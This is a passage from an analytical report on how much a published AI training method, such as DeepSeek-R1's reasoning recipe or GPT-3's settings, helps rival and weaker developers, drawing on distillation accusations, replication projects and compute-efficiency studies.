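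In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a much broader accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They said DeepSeek had used the material to train R1 and V3.

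The advisory is weak evidence about the R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled, and at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after that date. Those models could have contributed only to later DeepSeek models, such as the May 2025 version of R1 or later versions of V3. The list does not include o1, the model at the centre of the original accusation. The advisory also lists legal work, creative writing and question answering among the abilities DeepSeek allegedly copied, but not mathematics.

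China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Four of the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

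The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. In a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published descriptions of methods that other developers could test, which gives the second view some support. But a company can know how to train a model and still use a competitor's answers to save money.

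If the American official is right, Chinese developers are less knowledgeable than their models make them look, and publishing American training methods would help them a great deal. Officials who hold this view have a strong reason to object when an American company says publication is harmless because a Chinese model has caught up.

Outsiders can look for signs that a rival's model depends on distillation. Such a model should struggle to surpass its teacher and should improve more slowly after losing access to it. Experiments on models too old to have seen the teacher's answers, like the one DeepSeek ran on Qwen2-Math-7B, show whether the rival's method works without those answers. The leader may have the best evidence in its records of who queried its models and what they asked for.

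### A different or more expensive method

Developers who set out to reproduce o1 tried very different methods. Huang and colleagues' group first used tree search to produce solutions, had GPT-4 refine some of the steps, and trained a model on the results, then turned to distillation. Huang and colleagues later described tree search as effective but potentially expensive and slow. A rival that had matched o1's scores with tree search would still have had good reason to read about a cheaper method.

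In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released a new version of its open-weight model Qwen3-235B. Epoch AI gives them similar combined scores, 147.4 and 145.8, with uncertainty ranges that overlap almost completely, but it estimates that Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much computing to train. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, and Alibaba may have saved some computing by training on the outputs of other companies' models. Still, if even a tenth of the difference came from better methods, xAI could have learned a lot from a company that had only just matched it.

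In such cases, publication mainly lowers the rival's costs. It may also give the rival a second method to combine with its own. If the rival's method is better, publication adds little, and the leader could learn more from the rival than the rival could from the leader. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's training method cost more or less than R1's.

Outsiders can measure part of the compute a model uses from its answers. Huang and colleagues compared average answer lengths to check that their model was not matching o1-preview just by writing far more. Training compute is harder to estimate, because outsiders can infer little about how many chips a company used for one model from how many it owns. A rival's later releases may be better evidence, because a rival whose method needs more compute will probably struggle to keep up when the leader scales up its more efficient one.

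### The right idea without the details

A rival may also have the same main idea as the leader but know fewer of the details. DeepSeek evidently regarded its unusually high clip ratio as a discovery, since the contributor list in *DeepSeek-R1* credits Zhibin Gou with proposing it and two colleagues with helping to show that it mattered. *DeepSeek-R1* also includes smaller discoveries. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift every 400 steps. In the last stage, it lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, from 1 to 0.7 because higher values produced incoherent text.

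A rival with a working model must already have settings that work, so it would not need these numbers to start. It might try one or two of them and find that its own training becomes faster or more stable. Because such a test takes few resources, the rival can adopt a better setting almost at once, but it could probably have found that setting itself if it had thought to look. The biggest gains are therefore likely to come from values that nobody would think to try.

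The rival's own reports are the best evidence of which details it knows, and its weights are much less useful. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included a full account of the training data. Anyone could download these models and measure what they do, but would still know very little about which problems their developers had used or discarded, and why.

### What failed experiments are worth

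Companies usually publish what worked, but failed experiments can be almost as useful. Suppose a developer is considering four approaches, only one of which works, and needs a month to build and test each. If it tries them in random order, it will have a working system after 2.5 months on average. A paper that rules out two of the failures reduces this to 1.5 months, and one that names the working approach reduces it to one month. Reporting the two failures therefore saves two-thirds as much time as naming the approach that works.

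*Scaling of Search and Learning*, which appeared in December 2024, treated search as central to reproducing o1. A month later, DeepSeek reported its failures with tree search and process reward models, and a team about to spend its budget on search could change its plans right away.

A rival that has already caught up gains less from published failures, since it no longer needs to find a first working method. They would mainly help it decide what to try next. If it were planning to add process reward models to a successful system, for example, DeepSeek's explanation of how models learn to exploit them could save it the work. If it had already run the same experiment and failed, it would learn only that somebody else had failed too. Companies rarely announce their failures, so the leader is unlikely to find out whether a rival has already run the experiment.

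Reports of failed experiments can also mislead, as DeepSeek's conflicting results with 7-billion-parameter models suggest. A rival could lose time if it abandoned a method too early because a famous company had reported a bad result. Publishing failed experiments probably speeds up the field on average, but it might leave a particular reader worse off.

### What old methods reveal about new ones

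A company that waits for a competitor to catch up usually has a newer method by the time it publishes. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so a paper on o1 in January 2025 would have described a system that OpenAI had already improved on. The old method may still be a good guide to the new one, since developers seldom start again from nothing, so releasing it may be less safe than it seems.

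Labs can reuse training methods in later models. DeepSeek used GRPO for both DeepSeekMath and R1, and OpenAI seems to have carried a good deal over from o3 to gpt-oss. A rival that knows the earlier method can concentrate on what has probably changed.

A paper can also reveal what its developer plans to do next. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek explained that it had not applied large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering because checking each answer took too long. It planned to use rejection sampling on software problems, or to run the checks separately so that training would not wait for them. It also expected to improve the model's use of tools such as search engines by building suitable practice tasks. A competitor could learn from these plans which problems are worth solving next and how it might solve them.

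Rivals can learn even from what a company leaves out. If it publishes everything about an old method except how it chose the training problems, they may suspect that it still chooses them the same way and considers this valuable. This would only be a guess, but it could help them decide where to put their own effort.

An estimate of how many months publication saves a rival should therefore include time saved on the leader's newer method. Suppose a rival has matched the old method and would match the new one in month 8 without help. If hints in the old recipe let it do so in month 6, publication saves it two months. A company that considered only the old method would report an effect of zero.

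These hints lose value as methods change. By April 2026, fifteen months after the R1 paper, DeepSeek was training more than ten specialist models and merging them, which nobody could have worked out from that paper alone. The old recipe had become a poor description of the current one, although DeepSeek probably still used parts of it. A leader that knows which parts of a method it still uses could publish the rest with less risk.

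### Why a leading rival may learn little

There is a good case that this matters less for frontier developers. They already have working systems, with software, data and staff organised around them. A published method has to be enough of an improvement to justify the disruption of adopting it, and many won't be. For example, a company that already used a carefully tuned version of PPO had little reason to switch to GRPO. And if other recipes resemble ScaleRL, where removing any single component mostly just slowed training, a rival that lacks one component of the leader's recipe may only need slightly more compute to get much the same result.

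Some rivals also catch up by doing familiar things well. In Interconnects, Lambert described R1 as the work of a lab that moved to reasoning models faster than many American companies. He saw Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in 2026, as a success in scaling up known areas such as data, algorithms and training environments. If he is right, the leader's advantage over a company like Moonshot may lie largely in chips, data and practice, which it cannot share in a paper. However, the American agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. If so, the model's success is weaker evidence of what Moonshot knows.

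A small saving can still be worth having. Suppose, using invented figures, that a frontier developer spends 50 million dollars on each large training run, and a rival's paper shows it how to save 10%. If changing its systems costs 8 million dollars, the developer is down 3 million after the first run and up 2 million after the second. It has already reached the old level of performance, so the method can't get it there sooner, but it can spend the savings on a larger run or more experiments. A comparison of test scores on the day of publication would rarely show this gain.

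A frontier rival with its own well-tested method would most plausibly gain a modest saving of this kind from an overtaken recipe. The main exceptions are a rival that depended heavily on distillation and a recipe whose main parts the leader still uses. The leader can judge the second risk better than outsiders because it knows which parts it still uses. It will find it much harder to learn how its rival caught up. The more confident a company is that publication will teach a rival nothing, the more evidence it should have, besides the rival's scores, of how that rival caught up.

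## What did weaker developers do with the DeepSeek-R1 recipe?

Many developers tried to reproduce R1 in early 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng et al., 2025) compares more than twenty attempts by universities, start-ups and large technology companies. These projects tried to teach smaller open models to reason like R1, and none rebuilt R1 at full size. The models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and most came from Alibaba's Qwen family.

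Weaker developers' attempts to build on R1 are probably the best evidence of what they gain from a published method, but DeepSeek had also released R1's weights. Anyone with enough chips could use the weights to distill R1 by training another model on its solutions. Projects that did this hardly needed the recipe, so a late publication containing only a recipe would have done little for them. Other projects relied on DeepSeek's description of its method and had their models practise on problems with known answers, as DeepSeek had done. Some projects did both.

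The table shows eight projects from roughly the first hundred days after R1's release. The scores are percentages of the 2024 AIME problems.

| Project | Starting model | Training material | Score | Used R1's outputs or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 220,000 mathematics problems with R1's solutions | 36.7 | Outputs |
| LIMO | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 problems with carefully chosen solutions | 57.1 | Outputs, partly |
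| Light-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | About 76,000 problems, then about 3,000 harder ones | 73.0 | Outputs |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Not listed | Not listed | Method |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8,000 problems | 36.7 | Method |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 problems | 50.0 | Method |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | 40,000 problems | 43.1 | Both |
| Skywork-OR1 | DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 105,000 mathematics problems, plus programming problems | 79.7 | Both |

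Not all of these developers were weak. ByteDance, which developed DAPO, owns TikTok and has far more money and staff than a university laboratory. Zhang and colleagues also set out to compare "competitive" reinforcement learning projects, so their comparison probably leaves out groups that tried the recipe and failed. The scores come from the projects' own papers.

### Training on R1's answers

DeepSeek had already shown that imitation works well. It fine-tuned six open models on about 800,000 examples and released them alongside R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the AIME problems, about three times as many as GPT-4o. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that DeepSeek made these models by supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Another developer with R1's answers could therefore do the same with tools it probably already had.

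When DeepSeek compared imitation with reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model, the model trained by imitation scored much higher on AIME. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that it also did better on graduate-level science questions (62.1% against 55.0%) and recent programming problems (57.2% against 40.2%). Reinforcement learning also took more work. It ran for over 10,000 steps with 512 answers in each, so the model had to write more than five million answers. The model trained by imitation went through 800,000 examples two or three times.

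DeepSeek concluded that training small models with its reinforcement learning method takes enormous computing power, and that these models may still do worse than ones trained to imitate a stronger model. It added that surpassing the best existing models may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

In its Open-R1 project, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, tried to build a public version of the missing data. It had R1 write two to four solutions to each of 220,000 mathematics problems, then checked most of the solutions with a program. A language model judged another 12%, since a program can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected way. Training on a subset of 94,000 problems gave better results than training on the larger set, possibly because the other problems were easier.

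Open-R1's model solved 36.7% of the AIME problems, while DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size solved 55.5%. The two started from different versions of the same Qwen model and trained on different examples, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the gap came from the data and how much from the training settings.

Light-R1 matched DeepSeek at a larger size by filtering its training problems more strictly. Its developers collected a million mathematics problems, had a small reasoning model try them, and threw out those it solved too often. They gave the remaining 76,000 or so to R1 and kept one correct solution for each problem it solved. For a second round of training, they chose about 3,000 problems that DeepSeek's distilled 32B model usually failed and R1 solved only sometimes. The resulting model scored 73.0%, compared with DeepSeek's 72.6%.

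LIMO needed far less data. Its developers narrowed tens of millions of problems to 817 and selected a solution to each for its clear structure and careful checking, drawing on solutions from human experts and several models, including R1. Fine-tuning on this set gave a score of 57.1%. A model can't learn much mathematics from 817 examples, so the Qwen model probably knew most of it already and learned mainly to write longer, more careful solutions. If so, weaker developers owed a good part of their success to Alibaba, which had paid to train the model and released it for free.

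These scores may somewhat overstate the models' ability. Zhang and colleagues found that only Light-R1 and LIMO described properly checking their fine-tuning data for problems from the tests. On the 2025 AIME, a safer test because its problems are newer, Light-R1 scored 64.3%, down from 73.0% on the 2024 exam, and LIMO scored 44.5%, down from 57.1%. OpenThoughts, another project that trained a 32B model on R1's answers, fell from 68.0% to 49.3%. R1 lost only about five points when DeepSeek tested it on fifteen problems from the 2025 exam. The imitators seem to have learned a narrower skill than their 2024 scores suggest, although the 2025 problems may also have been harder for small models.

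### Training with R1's method

The projects that used the method copied little of it. TinyZero, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, from the Chinese company StepFun, all used the older PPO algorithm instead of GRPO. Open-Reasoner-Zero also dropped the format reward, because its developers found that a well-designed prompt was enough for the model to learn the format. It still solved 48.1% of the AIME problems with a 32B model, about as many as DeepSeek's run on the same model.

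These projects kept the main idea of rewarding an ordinary model for correct answers. OpenAI had disclosed four months before R1 that reinforcement learning was central to o1. DeepSeek added that a simple check of the final answer was enough and that two more complicated approaches had failed. A short post with those two facts might have been enough to start several of these projects, though their developers would have had less reason to believe it without the scores and weights that came with R1.

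Two comparisons show how the method alone did against R1's outputs, since the projects in each began with the same open model.

| Starting model | Method alone | Fine-tuning on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.7 (SimpleRL-Zero), 43.3 (Oat-Zero) | 55.5 (DeepSeek) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 47.0 (DeepSeek), 48.1 (Open-Reasoner-Zero), 50.0 (DAPO), 60.4 (VAPO) | 72.6 (DeepSeek) |

In both comparisons, models trained on R1's outputs scored at least twelve points higher than models trained with its method. A difference of one or two points would mean little on a test of thirty problems. VAPO came closest at the larger model size, using a heavily modified version of PPO. For a small developer in early 2025, access to R1's weights was clearly more useful than its recipe.

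A better starting model could close the gap. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained its own 7B model, MiMo, and then used reinforcement learning on 130,000 problems. MiMo scored 56.4%, slightly more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. But few weaker developers can afford to train their own base model, as Xiaomi did.

The method also helped developers who already had a distilled model. DeepSeek had left reinforcement learning on its distilled models to "the broader research community", and several groups did this. DeepScaleR raised the 1.5B model's score from 28.9% to 43.1%. Skywork, another Chinese developer, raised the 32B model's score from 72.6% to 79.7%, so a model about one-twentieth the size of R1 nearly matched R1's 79.8% on this test. Similar projects gained about four to fourteen points.

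Someone who already has open weights or a supply of good answers can therefore still gain from a recipe. This matters for late publication because open models of similar ability are often available by the time a company publishes an overtaken method.

### What the first paper left out

Developers who used the method had to supply what DeepSeek had omitted in January. The largest omission was the training data. Zhang and colleagues list sixteen public collections of problems for reinforcement learning that other groups had prepared by the spring, ranging in size from about 1,000 to 773,000 problems.

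After downloading old exams, developers had to filter or rewrite the problems. Several groups had an existing model attempt each problem many times and kept those it solved only some of the time, as GRPO requires. DeepScaleR's developers found that many of the problems no model could solve had wrong or uncheckable answers. ByteDance rewrote its problems to have whole-number answers, which a checking program was less likely to misread. Big-Math, one of the largest collections, left out proofs, multiple-choice questions and questions with several parts.

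ByteDance also ran into the problem behind DeepSeek's unusual clip ratio. In its early runs with GRPO, the model's answers to some questions soon became almost identical, which is called entropy collapse and left the algorithm little to compare. Part of the cause was the usual limit on how far one update can raise the likelihood of a token. With a clip ratio of 0.2, a token with a 50% chance can rise to 60%, but a token with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2% before the limit removes any reward for going further. This makes it hard for an unusual but promising step to become more common.

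ByteDance raised the upper limit separately from the lower one and published the change in DAPO. VAPO then adopted it. DeepSeek's ratio of 10 was a much larger change. It would let the 1% token rise to 11%, and it effectively removed the lower limit, which a token could reach only if its likelihood were negative. ByteDance had therefore rediscovered the direction of DeepSeek's unpublished change but probably not its size.

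Developers who preferred PPO encountered a different omission. PPO's λ (lambda) setting controls how strongly the final reward affects earlier tokens. At the common value of 0.95, the direct effect shrinks by 5% with each token, so less than 1% of it is left a hundred tokens before the end. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens. Developers of another modified version of PPO, VC-PPO, identified this problem and set λ to 1 in one part of the algorithm so that the signal no longer faded. DeepSeek later published the same finding, reporting that raising λ from 0.95 to 1 brought PPO close to GRPO.

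Outsiders also found faults in the part of the recipe that DeepSeek had published. The developers of Oat-Zero noticed that the usual form of GRPO divides each answer's signal by the answer's length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other 10,000. Each token in the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. They also objected to dividing by the standard deviation, because this gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always answered right or nearly always answered wrong. Their version, Dr. GRPO, leaves out both divisions. DeepSeek's expanded paper still divides by the standard deviation.

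### Did the late details still save work?

When DeepSeek published its missing settings in September 2025, many of its readers had already spent months finding their own. For developers with a working system, the advice about λ mostly confirmed what VC-PPO had shown. The clip ratio was more useful, because these developers knew that a higher upper limit helped but probably hadn't tried one as high as 10. They could test it in a short run, although a value that worked for DeepSeek's large model could make a small one unstable.

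The details on distillation probably saved less. DeepSeek's first paper had left out the settings for its distilled models, so Zhang and colleagues collected the values that other projects used. Common learning rates were 0.00001 and 0.00005, with 96 or 128 examples in each batch. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives 0.00006 for the 32B model and 0.00008 for the 7B model, with batches of 64. Light-R1 had matched DeepSeek's 32B result without this information. Several projects had fallen well short with 7B models, so the higher rate was at least worth trying there.

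DeepSeek's late advice to start with a large enough model might have set some readers back. By then, SimpleRL-Zero, Oat-Zero and MiMo had all trained 7B models successfully. A newcomer who read only DeepSeek's paper might have given up on a small model that others already knew how to train.

Newcomers probably gained more from the September details than experienced groups did, since they had no settings of their own. But they could also read the replicators' papers, and many of the replicators had released their problem sets, which DeepSeek has never done. A cleaned set of 100,000 problems would have helped a beginner in late 2025 more than DeepSeek's exact learning rate.

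R1 has since become standard teaching material. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls R1's pipeline the reference implementation for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. It introduces the pipeline as two stages, a cold start followed by GRPO, although DeepSeek used four. Many readers presumably learn the recipe from summaries like this one, so they can start a project without seeing the settings for the later stages.

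Small projects have continued to appear. *PocketRL* (November 2026) is about training a 7B model by reinforcement learning on a single RTX 5090, a graphics card sold mainly for gaming computers. It cites the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's paper and the original GRPO paper, along with two later studies of R1-Zero-style training and several memory-saving techniques. A developer with one card needs those techniques at least as much as the settings DeepSeek chose for a cluster of 512 chips.

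The late details seem to have saved established groups some experiments and given newcomers a safer starting point. Nobody appears to have measured either effect, but both were probably modest because other people had published so much good work in the meantime.

### Estimates from the GPT-3 generation

The replications show what weaker developers achieved, but not how much time the recipe saved them. The most detailed attempt to estimate such savings concerns GPT-3, which OpenAI made public in May 2020. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* and companion reports, Cottier (2022) studied how nine language models of that generation were developed. His figures are one researcher's judgements from around the end of 2022, based on published records, conversations with people who had trained such models, and a good deal of guesswork. He gave each figure a range that he was 90% confident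 contained the true value.

| What became public, or might have | Who gained | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of GPT-3 | Google and DeepMind | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
| GPT-3's settings | Anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8% of the compute cost | 1% to 20% |
| GPT-3's settings | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had released it | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
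| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had released it | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset and the code to prepare it, if available | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |

EleutherAI is a research collective whose contributors mostly worked on its models part-time. It wanted to replicate GPT-3 and in February 2022 released a smaller model with 20 billion parameters. That May, Meta released OPT-175B, a full-size replica of GPT-3.

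The six-month estimate for Google and DeepMind is the most important and one of the least certain. Cottier first asked when people would have expected a model like GPT-3, given how fast training runs had been growing. One of his three methods gave dates from 9 to 75 months after GPT-3 appeared, depending on the trend line. He settled on 11 months overall, then lowered his estimate of the speed-up to six after talking to researchers. One thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs towards large models about a year early. A former Google engineer found it impressive but not surprising. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind said it "did add an organizational push" towards scaling up.

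His derivation of the 8% is clearer. He guessed that developers spend about 35% of their compute on finding good settings, while a researcher at an AI company suggested about 10%. He gave the researcher's figure three times the weight of his own, for an average of about 16%, then halved it because a developer without GPT-3's settings could have started from those of similar models. He estimated that Meta spent about $6 million on compute for OPT-175B, which would make knowing the settings worth roughly $440,000, with a range from $68,000 to $1.6 million.

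He thought training code would have helped EleutherAI about four times as much as Meta, because Meta had more engineers and they were more experienced. EleutherAI's contributors worked on their program for over a year. The largest developers would have gained even less, since they already had private programs that did the same job. He was 90% confident that code released a year or more after a model would speed up the leading developers' later models by at most a month. He made an exception for code with a major efficiency gain that was new even to them.

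The estimates suggest that early news mainly affects leading developers, while details can help weaker ones even when they arrive late. Rethink Priorities attributes this to what each group lacked. Google and DeepMind had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but hadn't realised how useful one would be. DeepMind had a better model seven months after OpenAI published. Other developers could also read how useful such a model was, but they were short of compute and skilled people, and the first successful replica took 23 months.

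This pattern partly supports the usual defence of late publication. A company that waits until its strongest rivals have caught up probably publishes little that would surprise them. But EleutherAI, a weaker developer, would have saved about as much time by using GPT-3's code in 2021 as in 2020, because it was still writing its own.

The pattern only partly carries over to reasoning models, because published details help weaker developers more when someone else has already paid for the most expensive step. In the GPT-3 generation, a developer had to train the whole model from scratch, and Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that nobody had done this without the involvement of a company with more than $10 million. In 2025, the replicators could download a capable base model and add reasoning to it.

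### How one release leads to another

A publication can also help people who never read it. In what Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade", the spread of tools, datasets, smaller models and published details speeds up the spread of a closed model, because each release leaves the next group with less to do.

He rated open software tools as the most important cause of these cascades, followed by details that build up over many papers, and then by smaller open models and open datasets. Megatron-LM, a program that the chip company Nvidia released for training large models, made up a significant part of the code for both EleutherAI's and Meta's models. Weaker developers also helped stronger ones. Meta used part of the Pile, EleutherAI's public collection of text, to train OPT-175B. He thought this might have saved Meta more than a week.

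Developers built on R1, and on each other's work, more quickly. DeepSeek released a distilled 1.5B model, and DeepScaleR's developers improved it with reinforcement learning. Light-R1's developers then used DeepScaleR to find difficult problems for their own dataset. Hugging Face's Open-R1 collection supplied most of the 72,000 problems that made up the larger part of Open-Reasoner-Zero's training set. All of this happened in little more than three months.

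Cascades make the effect of a publication harder to calculate. If Open-R1 saved StepFun two weeks of collecting problems, DeepSeek deserves some of the credit, because Hugging Face would not have started Open-R1 without R1. A company that counts only the developers who will use its paper directly could leave out a large share of the time saved. But a late publication may matter less, because the cascade from someone else's release may already have filled the same gaps.

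Publicity can matter as much as content. Cottier ranked publicity first among the factors that sped up the spread of models like GPT-3. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed close to zero for about seven weeks after the paper came out, then rose steeply when people with early access began posting examples of what it could do. GRPO's sudden fame after R1 is a similar case.

### What would have happened without R1?

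None of this evidence shows what would have happened in 2025 if DeepSeek had published nothing. The replicators used R1, but some of them might have reached similar results a few weeks or months later by another route. Cottier had the same difficulty with GPT-3, and the wide ranges in his estimates reflect that uncertainty.

Moonshot's paper on Kimi k1.5, published the same day as DeepSeek's, makes the question especially hard. According to Zhang and colleagues, Moonshot had shown that its simple form of reinforcement learning could train a 72B model without becoming unstable, so developers could have started from that paper instead. They might have been slower to notice or trust it, because they couldn't download Kimi k1.5 and test it. But TinyZero and SimpleRL-Zero used so few of DeepSeek's details that their developers could probably have built them from Moonshot's paper with little delay.

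Replacing R1's weights would have been harder than replacing its method, because Moonshot kept its own model's weights private. Alibaba had released QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model whose solutions other developers could have trained on, but it solved only 50.0% of the AIME problems. Light-R1 reached 73.0% by learning from R1, and a project that learned only from QwQ would have struggled to do as well. Without DeepSeek's release, the developers who trained on R1's answers would probably have lost more than those who used its method.

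## How much can a developer with little compute gain from a published method?

Even the projects that built on R1 and started from free models needed their own chips. A published method's value to a small developer therefore depends on how much computing it saves and whether the developer can afford the rest.

### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Chips convert an investment *i* into an amount of computing, and training methods convert the computing into performance *p*:

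$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Cheaper chips improve *f<sub>h</sub>* and better methods improve *f<sub>a</sub>*. Each improvement lets more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect) and lets each developer train a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

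Suppose a capability needs 100 units of compute, and a company publishes a method that makes training four times as efficient. The capability then needs only 25 units. A developer with 30 units can now reach it, but one with 10 units still can't.

| Compute the developer has | Worth with the new method, in old units | Can it reach the capability? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 40 | No |
| 30 units | 120 | Yes, for the first time |
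| 1,000 units | 4,000 | Yes, as before |

The publication still helps the developer with 10 units, which now needs 2.5 times as much compute as it has instead of ten times. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years. At that rate, the developer could close the remaining gap in about two years and eight months without spending more.

Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to stay ahead as capabilities spread, since each improvement also gives them better models. This assumes that everyone gets the improvement at once. When a developer publishes a method late, it already uses that method. If the method makes compute four times as effective, a publisher with 1,000 units has the equivalent of 4,000 old units both before and after it publishes, while the 30-unit developer goes from 30 to 120. The publisher's advantage over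 that developer falls from 133 to 1 to 33 to 1, which is the ratio of their compute budgets. Late publication therefore has mostly an access effect.

The remaining gap matters more for some tasks than for others. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders gain little on tasks with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where programs passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. It considers two developers who both benefit from better chips and methods, one increasing its spending exponentially and the other keeping it fixed. The gap between them eventually shrinks to zero on any score with an upper limit, but persists on a score without one unless that score grows extremely slowly with compute.

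Fogelson and colleagues compare two engineers who use AI to write code. One gives it tasks of a fixed length and wants them done correctly, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants it to work alone for as long as possible, and a bigger budget may always help with that. They also calculate that halving a language model's error rate takes about 90 times as much compute under a common scaling rule. By the same rule, a method that makes training four times as efficient would lower an error rate of 10% only to about 8%.

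### Separating methods from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of recent progress came from compute and how much from better methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then ran a regression, a statistical calculation that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result:

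$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is a model's score, adjusted for guessing, and *C<sub>i</sub>* is the compute used to train it. The term *δ<sub>t</sub>* is progress shared by all developers in a period, *ν<sub>j</sub>* is a particular developer's technique, and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is anything specific to one model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute raised these log-odds by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%.

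The equation can also express the gain from better methods as an equivalent increase in compute. Shared progress raised the log odds by 0.69 between the first period and the last, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10<sup>0.69/0.79</sup>, or about 7.5. The same calculation for individual companies shows that the most efficient used compute about 61 times as well as the small developers used as the baseline, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as well.

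How much these differences matter depends on model size. Mertens and colleagues compared the best models at the start and end of their data, then the smallest models that could score at least 15%.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Flan UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | Up about 5,000-fold | Down about 50-fold |
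| Change in log odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| From shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| From the developer's technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| From the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

At the frontier, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of performance, and growth in compute alone could explain all of the improvement. For small models, shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally. Together they made up for a 50-fold cut in compute among major developers, or about 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

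A small developer could gain at most the 61-fold difference from an efficient company's methods, and would probably gain far less. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets, skilled engineers and "teacher" models for distillation as part of a developer's technique, and a paper provides none of these. Even within one company, efficient models got about 41 times as much from their compute as inefficient ones, so knowing a company's methods doesn't guarantee results as good as its best.

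The 50-fold fall may also partly reflect how compute was counted. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining what was left. Mertens and colleagues estimate compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that formula, their figure for Minitron corresponds to only about 100 billion tokens, so it seems to leave out the much larger amount of compute used to train the original model. A developer that knew how to make Minitron would still need a bigger model to start from.

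### Methods that work better with more compute

The worked example assumed that the method was equally useful to everyone. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue that the most important methods of the past decade were not equally useful to everyone. They measure a method by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance and the new one needs *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). In the example the gain was 4, because the new method needed 25 units of compute and the old one needed 100.

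For a scale-dependent method, *f*(*C*) rises with *C*. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an illustration with invented numbers, in which dividing a model into specialised experts saves 10% at 10<sup>20</sup> training operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. The publisher in the worked example might likewise have measured its fourfold gain in a very large run. If the gain were only twofold for a capability that used to need 100 units, that capability would still need 50, and the developer with 30 could not reach it.

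Gundlach and colleagues tested this on very small language models, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. They removed or replaced one modern component at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the change of architecture described below, gives a factor of 21.7, but the actual combined gain was a factor of 7.9.

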